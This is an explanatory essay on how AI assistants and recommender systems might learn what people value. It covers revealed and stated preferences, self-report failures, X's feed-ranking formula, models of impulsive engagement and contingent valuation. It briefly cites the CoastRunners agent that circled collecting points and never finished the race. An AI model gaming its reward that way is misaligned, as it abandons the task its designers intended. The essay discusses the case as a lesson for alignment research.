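# Values cards and other ways of asking people what they value, and where self-report fails

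## What a system needs to know about the people it serves

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and recording it in a form that someone else can act on. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have long done this. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because software now makes many small decisions on people's behalf. A recommender system picks the next video or article a person sees. An AI assistant decides how to carry out a request and, increasingly, what to do without one.

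A system needs some record of what matters to the person it serves. Designers can infer this from behaviour, ask people to choose between options, have them rate values in a questionnaire, or interview them and write down what they pay attention to when making a choice that matters to them, which is what a "values card" records. These methods can give different results for the same person, and most disputes in the field start from those differences.

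### Why instructions run out

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the obvious way to avoid the problem, building a system that does what people tell it to do, is too literal. King Midas suffered because he got exactly what he asked for. In the computer game CoastRunners, an artificial agent trained to get a high score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

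A system that understands what people intend would do better, but Gabriel points out that it may already need to know their preferences and values to work out what they mean. Instructions also don't cover situations nobody foresaw, and a person can intend something because of bad information.

Ordinary requests show the same gap. Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may want several. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, and probably doesn't want it rewritten in another language. They might not mention the language even when asked about their final goals. So an assistant needs some information that people don't volunteer. OpenAI similarly wants its models to work to understand the user's goals and to clarify assumptions, according to *sharing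 the latest model spec*.

This matters more once an assistant keeps working after the conversation ends. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that carry on with a project in the background. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, groups them with Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. An investor quoted in the Hindustan Times article *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* says that what is new about Muse and a rival from the startup Instinct is that they can act before the user asks. Muse can return to the user for a decision or an approval, but somebody still has to decide which matters deserve an interruption. Such agents can draw on a user's preferences, schedules and previous instructions (Shivam, *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*), which together form a rather mixed record.

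Recommenders often have no instructions to follow and must rely on clicks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that many papers on recommendation treat the task as showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that this is what they find most rewarding. That assumption is doubtful because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, a person can click on a link without gaining anything from it and without the click reflecting their values.

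### Preference, goal, norm and value

In everyday speech, "what I want" can mean four different things, and a system that stores them all under one heading will make mistakes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the example of choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend. With a few added details, this choice involves all four.

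A preference ranks options, such as the small noodle place over the sports bar. It doesn't include a reason, and it depends on what the person currently knows about the options. If the noodle place turns out to have a loud band tonight, the ranking may flip even though nothing deeper has changed. A goal is a result to bring about, such as sitting down by seven so that a friend can catch the last train. Once they are seated, that goal is complete. A norm is a shared rule or expectation, for example that whoever did the inviting pays, or that nobody cancels an hour beforehand. People can follow a norm faithfully without caring much about it.

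Klingefjord and his co-authors, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define a value as a criterion for choosing that matters to a person beyond its usefulness for some further end. When someone is choosing a place to meet a friend, "Is it open?" is a purely practical criterion, while "Will it give us the intimacy I want with this friend?" is a value.

The difference affects what the assistant should do when the first plan fails. Suppose the noodle place is full. If the person preferred that restaurant, the assistant should look for a table on another night. If the aim was to eat by seven, anywhere quick and nearby will do. If the person valued intimacy, a takeaway on a bench by the river might be better than any restaurant still taking bookings. An assistant that knows the value can work out what would count as a substitute, which it can't do from a ranking of restaurants.

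Gabriel defines values differently, as roughly facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. Klingefjord and colleagues find that too vague to build on, though they concede that their own line between practical criteria and the rest is not sharp either. For example, someone might want intimacy at dinner for itself or as a way to keep the friendship alive. Which it is depends on how the person regards it, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition therefore relies on people's own testimony, but they report that people asked outright about their values usually talk about goals, norms, rules or slogans instead.

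### Four records of Maya's evenings

Maya is an invented person. She has a close friend who is free to talk every evening this week, and an assistant that she has allowed to plan her evenings. The assistant holds four records about her:

- On 6 of 7 evenings she watches short videos although the friend is free to talk.
- In a survey she says she would rather call the friend.
- Her answers to a values questionnaire put benevolence first, meaning roughly care for the people close to her.
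- In an interview she says that a good call is one where she notices what her friend leaves unsaid.

Which of these should the assistant follow?

There is a decent case for using the viewing log, because it is the only record of Maya giving up one thing for another, and the assistant gets it without anyone filling in a form. Gabriel grants that a system can use such behaviour to respond to people in real time. An assistant that followed the log would queue videos and keep the calendar clear.

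The log doesn't record why Maya watched the videos. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a record of choices mixes values with impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and offers no way of separating them. The log would show the same six evenings of videos whether Maya loves videos, was too tired to talk, meant to watch a single clip and lost track of time, or has been avoiding this friend since a quarrel. Each explanation would call for a different plan. The log also covers only the evenings that happened, so it doesn't show what she would do if the friend rang in tears. Gabriel makes the general point that rare cases like emergencies may be the morally important ones.

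Maya's survey answer compares calls with videos, which is the choice the assistant faces, but it leaves out how often and under what conditions she would want to call. "I would rather call" could mean one call a week or seven, and she might want to talk at six but not at ten. An assistant that took the answer at face value would book a call every night, and Maya would probably be cancelling them within days. The answer also doesn't distinguish calls she wants to make from calls she feels obliged to make.

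Benevolence, the questionnaire's result, applies to the widest range of situations. If the friend moved abroad or Maya's mother fell ill, it would still have some bearing on Maya's evenings, when the survey answer might have none. But it is nearly useless for planning a Tuesday, because calling the friend, cooking for a sister and sitting with a neighbour are all benevolent. Klingefjord and colleagues make this complaint about one-word values in general, which they say contain too little to shape what a model does.

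The interview is the most useful of the four once a call is going to happen. Noticing what someone leaves unsaid takes attention and time, and is easier by voice than by text, so the assistant wouldn't fit the call into the ten minutes while the pasta boils or offer to send the friend a cheerful message in Maya's name. But her remark doesn't cover how such calls compare with sleep or how often she wants them, and she could know exactly what makes a call good yet want only one a month.

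None of the four is enough alone, because each gives different information. A sensible assistant would use the survey to decide what to help her with, the interview to decide how, and the log as a clue to what gets in the way. It might suggest one call, early on an evening when she isn't worn out, leave the other six evenings as they are, and ask her afterwards how the call went.

This plan may give too much weight to Maya's survey answer. People tend to say worthy things about friendship, the videos may be the rest she needs, and six evenings of watching them may be better evidence of what she values than one sentence. That is why the plan suggests only one call, which takes half an hour and which she can decline. Blocking the videos would need much better evidence than a survey answer.

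Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that serves every expressed wish will reinforce momentary impulses that the person later rejects, while one that looks for "true" values without firm constraints may project its own interpretation onto them. Anthropic tries to avoid both problems by asking Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing without making too many assumptions about what they "really" want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an assistant to the standards of a good assistant instead of treating preferences as the target, because people's preferences shift over time and between contexts. An assistant held to those standards would still need to find out what each person cares about.

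The standard behind much of this discussion is endorsement on reflection: a person's approval of a value or choice after better information, time or reasoning. Anthropic applies it to dependence. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be perfectly content, on reflection, never to learn how to write it, and then relying on Claude does them no harm. For Maya a rough version would be to ask her on Sunday, rested and with the week behind her, which evenings she is glad about. Her answer might match any of the four records, or none of them. (Philosophers disagree about how much reflection counts, and of what sort.)

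### Three ways a self-report can fail

A self-report is anything a person says about their own preferences, values, reasons or experience. Maya's survey, questionnaire and interview are self-reports, but the viewing log is not.

Suppose the assistant trusts the survey and arranges calls, and each time Maya finds that she would rather have had the evening to herself. Her answer was a poor guide. This could have happened for at least three reasons, which need different fixes.

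Maya may not have known. She was thinking of calls from years ago, when she and her friend had the same job and the same complaints. She answered honestly, so promising her anonymity would change nothing. Better evidence would have to come from outside her answer, for instance from trying a few calls and comparing them with her forecast.

Or she may have known she wanted the videos but given another answer, because scrolling sounds worse than friendship and the survey had her name on it. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem when values are collected publicly. Contributors are under social pressure, and some offer slogans such as "Family Values", which may signal loyalty to a group or stand in for a worked-out position. Privacy could help, as could a question that makes neither answer embarrassing.

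The remaining possibility is that the wording of the question changed her answer. The survey asked her to choose between "call your friend" and "watch short videos". If it had offered "make conversation" and "rest" instead, she might have chosen rest, even on the same evening and with the same two activities in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such framing effects among the systematic ways people depart from the textbook model of rational choice. They also hold that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If they are right, people sometimes have no settled answer before they are asked, so "distortion" is not always the right word for the effect of the wording.

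This problem is harder in the interview. Maya may have spent years listening for what her friend leaves unsaid and only now found words for it. Or the interviewer may have suggested the idea, and she liked how it sounded. The transcript could end with the same sentence either way. Edelman and colleagues see the same difficulty in long exchanges between people and AI systems, where it becomes hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted.

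Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. A long, probing interview may help someone work out what she thinks, but each extra question is another chance to suggest an answer to her. People filling in an anonymous tick-box form have no one to impress, but they also get much less help working out what they think. Watching what people do avoids asking them, but it doesn't show why they do it.

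The mismatch between Maya's survey and her log does not by itself show that any of this happened. She may know that she would rather call someone, say so truthfully, and give the same answer however the question is worded. She may watch videos anyway because calling takes effort at nine in the evening and the next clip plays automatically. In that case her survey answer is accurate, and a system that inferred her preference from the log would get it wrong.

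An accurate report of what a person wants can also fall short of what they would endorse. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do. Suppose Maya's friends have moved away one after another over ten years. She says that evenings alone suit her, and this accurately describes what she now wants. A better-worded survey would not show whether she would approve of wanting so little.

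## Inferring what people want from what they do

Maya's viewing log is the only one of her four records that she made without trying to tell anyone anything. Many economists would start with the log. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose among the available options. There are better reasons to trust revealed preferences than convenience.

When Maya spends an evening watching videos, she gives up that evening, whereas ticking "I would rather call my friend" takes a second and commits her to nothing. Choosing also takes no skill with words, so even a four-year-old can do it, as can someone who goes blank when an interviewer asks what matters to her. A phone records more of Maya's decisions in a week than the number of survey questions she would answer in a year, so a system can compare her Tuesdays with her Sundays, or the nights she got home late with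 the nights she didn't. Some of the case for relying on choices is moral, because a planner who sticks to what people choose has less room to substitute his own idea of a good evening for theirs.

### From choices to a number

In a 1938 paper the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices from budgets, without first assuming preferences or utilities that nobody can observe. For this he needed a rule of consistency, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she can still afford the first. In symbols, let x be the basket she buys at prices p, let y be a different basket that she buys at prices p′, and let p·x be the cost of x at prices p. Then:

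if p·y ≤ p·x, then p′·x > p′·y.

The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time. The strong axiom extends it to chains, so if a buyer's choices put x above y and y above z, they never put z above x. According to the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*, a buyer's demand fits some ranking of baskets exactly when it obeys the strong axiom. If it also meets a continuity condition, a utility function reproduces her choices, and an observer could in principle write that function down without asking her anything.

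Maya breaks the weak axiom within a week. Suppose she called her friend on the seventh evening. She had the same two options every night, took the videos six times and made the call once. Choice models cope with this by letting the appeal of each option vary randomly around an average. Let d be the average advantage of the videos over the call. If the random part of the difference follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the probability that she watches videos is

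P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Rearranging gives e^d = P/(1 − P), the odds of videos against a call. Maya's odds are 6 to 1, so d = ln 6, or about 1.79. If d were zero, she would be equally likely to choose either. The unit depends on how much her evenings vary, so 1.79 doesn't translate into minutes or money.

Seven evenings are too few for a precise estimate of d. The standard error on 1.79 is about 1.08, and d would have been 0.92 if Maya had watched videos on five evenings instead of six. With 600 video evenings out of 700, the estimate would be the same but the standard error would fall to 0.11. We can also use the model to estimate how much circumstances matter. If Maya splits evenly between calls and videos on days when the call is set for six o'clock, d is zero on those days, so the early slot is worth 1.79 units to the call. This estimate is useful for planning her week and doesn't require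 her to explain her choices.

But two different women could have produced this log. One loves the videos and finds them better than the call by 1.79 units on average. The other finds the call better by one unit whenever she stops to consider it, so she would watch videos on only 26.9% of evenings if she always considered the choice. But on 80.5% of evenings the next clip starts before she has considered anything, so her share of video evenings is 0.805 + 0.195 × 0.269, or about 0.857, which is six in seven. The formula gives d = 1.79 for both women, which has the wrong sign for the second. Logging seven hundred evenings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

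Amartya Sen, whom Edelman and colleagues cite on this point, is among the best-known critics of inferring a person's benefit from her choices. The main objection is the same problem we saw with Maya's log, that a choice shows which option a person picked but not why. It also applies to the one evening that seems to show that she values friendship, since she may have called only because it was her turn and she would have felt guilty if she hadn't.

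None of this matters much if the assistant is only predicting what Maya will do tonight. "Videos, six to one" is a good guess whatever her reasons. Problems arise when the assistant uses the same number to decide what to offer her.

### How X ranks a feed

Social feeds now make this inference on a very large scale. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reported that on January 20, 2026 the social network X released the code behind its "For You" feed, which scores posts by predicting people's preferences from their past behaviour.

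The documentation that X (2026) published with an updated release in May describes the steps. The system fetches a user's recent history of likes, replies, shares and so on. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everywhere else. For each candidate, a model built on the same design as xAI's Grok then estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

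score = Σ (weight × P(action)).

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed, after adjustments such as keeping one author from filling the screen.

The negative weights are a strength because they let people object with a tap. They help less with Maya's problem, since someone who watches until midnight and regrets it has no particular reason to block the people who made the clips.

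The weights also don't come from the user. X can predict from her behaviour how likely she is to reply to a post, but it has to decide what a reply is worth. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that the company had published the structure of the formula without the weights. A later release apparently includes them. An undated blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of viewing, but its writer went through the code with the help of AI, so the figures need checking. The post also explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that rarer actions need larger weights to affect the ranking, so a reply doesn't simply count as ten likes. As far as the documentation shows, X treats an angry reply and an affectionate one as the same kind of action.

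X's code is evidence about X alone. TikTok and YouTube, where someone like Maya might well spend her evenings, may weigh things differently.

### When only part of the user is choosing

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that bad feeds would remain a problem even if a platform cared only about its users' welfare and not about advertising money. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness, while the guest hopes somebody will move the bowl.

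Their model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, which they call system 1 and system 2. The user views items one at a time, and each takes time that would be worth W if spent on something else. At first, each item is worth v̄ on average to the reflective part. After each item, there is a probability q that further items continue to have this value. With probability 1 − q, all further items are worth nothing to the reflective part.

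If she were wholly reflective, she would leave at that point. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive part, and when it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. The second begins when she has had enough, lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and costs her W each time. Her expected net benefit S and session length T are

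E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective part decides whether to open the app. If E[S] would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that for Maya W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.8, so she wants five clips on an average evening. Now suppose the platform makes its clips steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Clips per session | Net benefit to Maya |
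|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can measure the middle column but not the last one. Every change looks like an improvement until, just above p = 0.909, Maya stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

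Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform leaves p at zero and raises q to 8/9, so that the clips hold her considered interest for longer, the average session is again nine clips, but her net benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell these two cases apart from session length. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a third-party browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user's own good. With only her activity to go on, it would have the same difficulty and end up promoting whatever engages her most. Maya's assistant would too if it had only the log.

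Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose clips that appeal to the impulsive part are also a little better, so that v̄ = 3 + 0.8p. Then Maya's benefit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The platform, using session length as its guide, would keep raising p to about 0.93, where she gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, either it is more moreish or it holds the user's considered interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This can happen even to a user with no impulsive side. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, users lose little when a platform maximises engagement.

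A platform needs other data to find out which situation it is in, though perhaps not much. It could ask Maya how many clips she meant to watch. If she says five and the log shows nine, she watched four extra clips. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to four gives p = 0.8. The platform could also look at other behaviour, such as how many people open the app at all. In the model, the reflective part makes that decision, so it is better evidence of benefit than the decision to keep watching.

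This gives Maya's log more credit than it seemed to deserve. If she opened the app deliberately on six evenings, she expected to gain from it, even if she then stayed too long. But the model simply assumes that opening the app is a considered decision and that she forecasts her benefit correctly, and plenty of people open an app because their phone buzzed. It is a theoretical model with no data behind it. It proves that engagement can mislead a platform with good intentions but gives no idea how often this happens. (Studies that compare engagement with what users say they want come later.)

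### Throwing out the bad choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the guide to a person's welfare while accepting that people choose inconsistently. They drop the claim that choices reveal some underlying aim, and argue instead that choices arguably deserve respect because they are choices, "not because they reflect something else". This partly answers Sen's criticism that choice-based methods miss people's reasons, since their method doesn't claim to find them.

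They describe each choice by the set of options X and an "ancillary condition" c. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the time of day or which option is the default, that may affect the choice but isn't part of what the person gets. Without some distinction between options and conditions, nobody could learn anything from behaviour. If "a call on a rainy Tuesday after a bad meeting" counts as a separate option, Maya will face it only once, and there will be no other choices to compare it with.

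Their replacement for revealed preference is strict:

x P* y if, in every relevant situation (X, c) where both x and y are available, the person does not choose y.

In words, x ranks above y only if she never picks y when she could have had x. This relation never runs in a circle, and if she chose an option from a set in a situation that counts, nothing else in that set ranks above it. But it doesn't rank Maya's two options, because she chose each at least once when the other was available, and the six-to-one score makes no difference. Bernheim and Rangel consider going with the majority and see two problems. There is no neutral way to count situations, and people may decide best in a rare one.

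To get more out of the method, they remove some situations from the record, mainly those in which the person misunderstood what she was choosing because of faulty attention, memory or forecasting. For example, American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes from their behaviour that they wanted to be hit. Evidence for removing a choice can come from psychology or neuroscience, or more simply from the person's own statement that she overlooked something.

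Suppose that on each of the six video evenings Maya expected to watch one clip and then watched for two hours. An analyst might exclude all six because she misjudged what she was choosing. Only the evening she called would remain, so the call would rank above the videos. Another analyst might keep those six and exclude the seventh because Maya called only after a reproachful message had rattled her. The videos would then rank above the call.

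### Who decides which choices count?

Edelman and colleagues think this problem defeats the repair, at least as a defence of using preferences as the basic material. They describe welfare economists who exclude choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. They argue that a set of preferences can't determine which conditions those are, so the economist has to bring in an outside judgement about human flourishing or authenticity.

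This slightly oversimplifies Bernheim and Rangel. Labelling the time of day as ancillary doesn't remove any choice from the record; removal is a separate step and needs its own argument. But the challenge applies to both steps, and Bernheim and Rangel themselves expect analysts to disagree about what counts as ancillary.

How far the challenge succeeds depends on the kind of case. With the pedestrians, the economist needs one outside premise, that people choose better when they know what they are choosing. This is a value judgement, but a minimal one that people who disagree about almost everything else can accept. The rest is a question of fact about what the pedestrian noticed. The same is true of Maya's evenings if she really did expect a single clip.

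Now suppose she isn't mistaken about anything. At six she plans to call at nine, but at nine she watches videos instead, knowing she will be there until eleven. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a reversal like this. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in, and others would trust the later one because she doesn't feel what the reward is worth until then. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone can't settle this. Letting her choose which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she would have to do that in advance, and whether to trust choices made in advance is the point in dispute. So they keep both choices and accept that the two options can't be ranked.

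The criticism from Edelman and colleagues holds against anyone who wants a verdict in this second kind of case. Kleinberg and colleagues reach one only by treating the reflective part's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences, which clicks can't establish. X's weights also add a judgment that doesn't come from the clicks. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the criticism here by declining to give a verdict. That is a reasonable position for an economist, but it is harder for Maya's assistant to adopt, because at nine o'clock it will either queue up the next clip or not.

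Edelman and colleagues go further and conclude that designers need a structured theory of what values are. The argument about exclusions doesn't support that conclusion, because the log could be missing something much smaller than a theory. Maya could say that her plans at six should count for more than her impulses at nine, and the assistant could act on that without any account of human flourishing. But it would then be relying on a self-report, and self-reports can fail in many ways. For example, she might answer differently if it asked her at nine.

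## Asking people to choose, rate or price options

Suppose Maya's assistant asks her whether it should keep Tuesday evenings free for a call to her friend. Her answer is a stated preference, which is one that someone expresses by choosing, rating or pricing options in a survey or feedback form. Economists have asked such questions for decades, often about things that aren't for sale, and have argued for nearly as long about whether the answers mean anything.

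### What behaviour can't show

If the assistant learned to find a café halfway between Maya and her friend and book it once a month, her log would give no hint of whether she wanted that. Companies have the same difficulty with products they haven't built yet, so their market researchers describe the product and ask. If it later goes on sale, they can check the answers. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, observe that such surveys tend to overstate moderately what people will pay, and that they predict relative demand better than absolute demand. (NOAA is the American government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, which had asked the panel whether courts could use surveys of this kind.)

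Some of what people care about hardly affects their behaviour. Someone in Ohio may want the Alaskan coast to stay clean without ever planning to see it. Economists call this a passive-use value. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989, the state of Alaska funded a survey of how much Americans would pay to prevent another such spill. Carson (2012), one of the economists who ran it, recalls that the total was about $3 billion, while an estimate of direct economic losses was $4 million. If the survey was even roughly right, an analyst who looked only at behaviour would have missed nearly all of the harm.

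Habit can also keep people's choices from showing what they want. Autoplay may be keeping Maya watching when she wants to call, but at lunchtime, when nothing is playing, she can say in one sentence that she wants to.

### Putting a price on an hour

Contingent valuation is the method behind the Exxon Valdez figure. Researchers describe a good that people can't buy, explain how people would pay for it, and ask what it is worth to them. They can ask for the most a person would pay, or they can hold a hypothetical referendum, asking whether the person would vote for a programme if it cost their household, say, $30. Each person votes on one amount, so researchers randomly assign different amounts to different groups. If 70% vote yes at $10, 50% at $30 and 20% at $80, the median willingness to pay is $30.

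Arrow and his fellow panellists preferred the referendum format, which asks people whether they would vote to pay a set amount. People rarely have to put a price on a clean coast, but many have voted on a school bond. The format also reduces the incentive to exaggerate. People who can name any sum may name a huge one to make a point, but someone who wouldn't pay $30 has no strategic reason to vote for paying it.

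In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between bundles of features. Maya might see a card with three options for Tuesday: two hours with her friend at a restaurant for $30, one hour on a park bench for nothing, or an evening at home. She picks one, and the next card changes the hours and the prices. After enough cards, an analyst can fit the choice formula that turned Maya's log into a number, this time with a weight for each feature. Suppose the result is

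V = 0.6 × hours with the friend − 0.05 × dollars.

An extra hour adds 0.6 to the score and each dollar subtracts 0.05, so an hour is worth 0.6/0.05 = 12 dollars to her. A two-hour dinner that costs $20 scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and staying at home scores zero. With those scores, the formula predicts that she would choose the dinner about 55% of the time. At $24 she would be equally likely to go or stay.

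Unlike the 1.79 from Maya's log, this number can be expressed in money, because the weights' shared unit cancels when we divide one by the other. If both weights were twice as large, Maya would choose more consistently, but an hour would still be worth $12. The result depends heavily on the cost weight, though. If dollars on a survey card bother her half as much as dollars on a bill, her cost weight in a restaurant would be −0.10, and an hour would be worth $6.

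### Answers that cost nothing

Economists call this kind of gap hypothetical bias. To measure it, Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to get both a hypothetical amount and a real payment. On average the hypothetical amount was 2.60 times the real one, but the median ratio was only 1.35. The average is higher because of a few very large ratios. The top ten average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54.

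The typical result in this collection doesn't match the common belief that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later and larger analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, did find a factor of two. Both figures depend on the assumption that what people pay in an experiment is what the thing is worth to them.

Murphy and colleagues also report that the ratio grows with the stated amount. Their simplest equation gives 1.84 at $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55. Elsewhere they quote a ratio of about one at $10, but the equation gives about two, so the direction is more reliable than the figures. Even the direction could partly be an artefact, because a study that happens to get high hypothetical answers will show both a high stated amount and a high ratio.

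Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment in Montana that helps show where the exaggeration comes from. Researchers asked one sample whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and gave a similar sample the chance to donate on the spot. More people said they would give than actually gave, but the amounts they named were close to what donors gave. People mostly overstated whether they would give, which is a problem for an assistant because most of what it would ask Maya has a yes-or-no answer.

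An assistant that only has to rank Maya's evenings doesn't need exact prices, because doubling every price wouldn't change the order. Murphy and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.89 between survey estimates and estimates from behaviour across earlier studies. But people may not inflate every price equally, and Maya may add more to the option that makes her look good.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

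A more damaging finding is that people's answers respond little to the size of what they are buying. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010, reprinting a 1992 monograph) is the best-known example. The survey asked what people would pay for a programme to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The programme would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, depending on the version of the survey. Average willingness to pay was as great for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

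People may well care less about each additional bird, which Arrow and colleagues say would explain why further birds are worth somewhat less, but not why their value drops to zero right after a first 2,000 for which people would pay a good deal. Another possible explanation is the survey's wording. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", and many respondents may have taken both to mean "hardly any". This weakens the study, but it isn't the only one with this kind of result. In a 1986 survey, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

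People may be paying for the pleasure of doing a good deed, which economists call warm glow and which doesn't depend on the number of birds. Nunes and Schokkaert, in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, measured warm glow with a list of attitude questions and estimated how much it added to each person's answer. The raw amounts didn't respond to scope as they should, but the amounts left after subtracting warm glow did. They also passed an adding-up test, which requires that what someone would pay for two goods together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first. This is encouraging, but the correction depends on a statistical model of people's motives, and analysts have some room to get a tidy result by choosing what to subtract.

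### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Hypothetical bias distorts the amounts people state, but the way a question is asked can also change the order of their preferences, as Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

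In each pair of bets, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. Carelessness would also have led students to choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet, but this was rare, and 144 students never did it.

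Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. With a $16 prize, that starting point is high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. One student said the two tasks gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

The experimenters then tried to rule out other explanations for the reversals. They tested 14 students individually, explained the rules at length, reminded them of their earlier answers and let them revise, and played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Under the selling rules, students did best by naming their true prices. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. In interviews afterwards, the experimenters showed some of them how reversals could lose them money. A student might value the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet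 at $3.88, but prefer to play the safe bet. She would buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $3.88, losing $3.62 without playing either bet. The experimenter could then repeat the cycle. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing this argument, but two insisted that their answers reflected what they felt.

Maya's answers about her evenings could conflict in a similar way. Given a choice between coffee nearby, which will almost certainly happen, and a weekend away with her friend, which will probably fall through, she might choose the coffee. If the assistant asked her to rate each plan from one to ten, she might rate the weekend higher. Asking her again in the same two ways wouldn't settle which answer is right. The experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are outside bets, and its pairs were chosen to produce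 them.

### What would make a survey usable

The lawsuits over oil spills forced economists to decide whether they could accept these results. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that they could not. Since a survey about a distant coast has no market outcome for comparison, they said, its answers can be trusted only if they are internally consistent, and above all if they pass adding-up tests. They knew of no survey that had passed. They attributed this to respondents having no definite preferences for a survey to measure, in which case a better questionnaire wouldn't help.

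The NOAA panel had been more favourable the year before. It accepted that hypothetical questions tend to inflate willingness to pay, but concluded that a careful survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages. It set demanding conditions for such a survey. Interviewers should normally meet respondents in person, describe the programme accurately, remind them of similar places that the oil hasn't touched, and ask them to vote on the programme at a stated price. Respondents should be able to decline to vote, and those who vote should say why. Where designers have a choice, they should lean towards the lower figure. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents didn't understand the task, or if the answers didn't vary adequately with the scale of the damage.

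That last condition shows that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject a survey in which people value 200,000 birds no more than 2,000, but they disagree about whether a good survey can avoid this. Both sides relied on evidence from interested parties. Diamond, Hausman and Desvousges had all testified to the panel for oil and chemical companies, and a state with a claim against Exxon had paid for the $3 billion estimate. Hausman criticized the method again in 2012, and Whitehead (2013) replied that the debate was still open.

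Diamond and Hausman's diagnosis is more convincing for questions about birds in a pond than for questions about an evening with a friend. Few respondents had thought about the birds before an interviewer asked about them. Maya has spent hundreds of evenings with this friend and knows roughly what one is like, so she has more to base her answer on.

Later work has focused on getting people to answer as they would if their answers had real consequences. Some researchers warn respondents beforehand that people exaggerate, a technique economists call cheap talk. Others remind respondents of their budgets, or discount answers from people who say they aren't sure. Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues collected compared results with and without such a technique, and the average ratio was lower with it in all nine. Across them, the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18. The unadjusted answers in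 those nine studies were unusually inflated, so there was more to correct than in most surveys.

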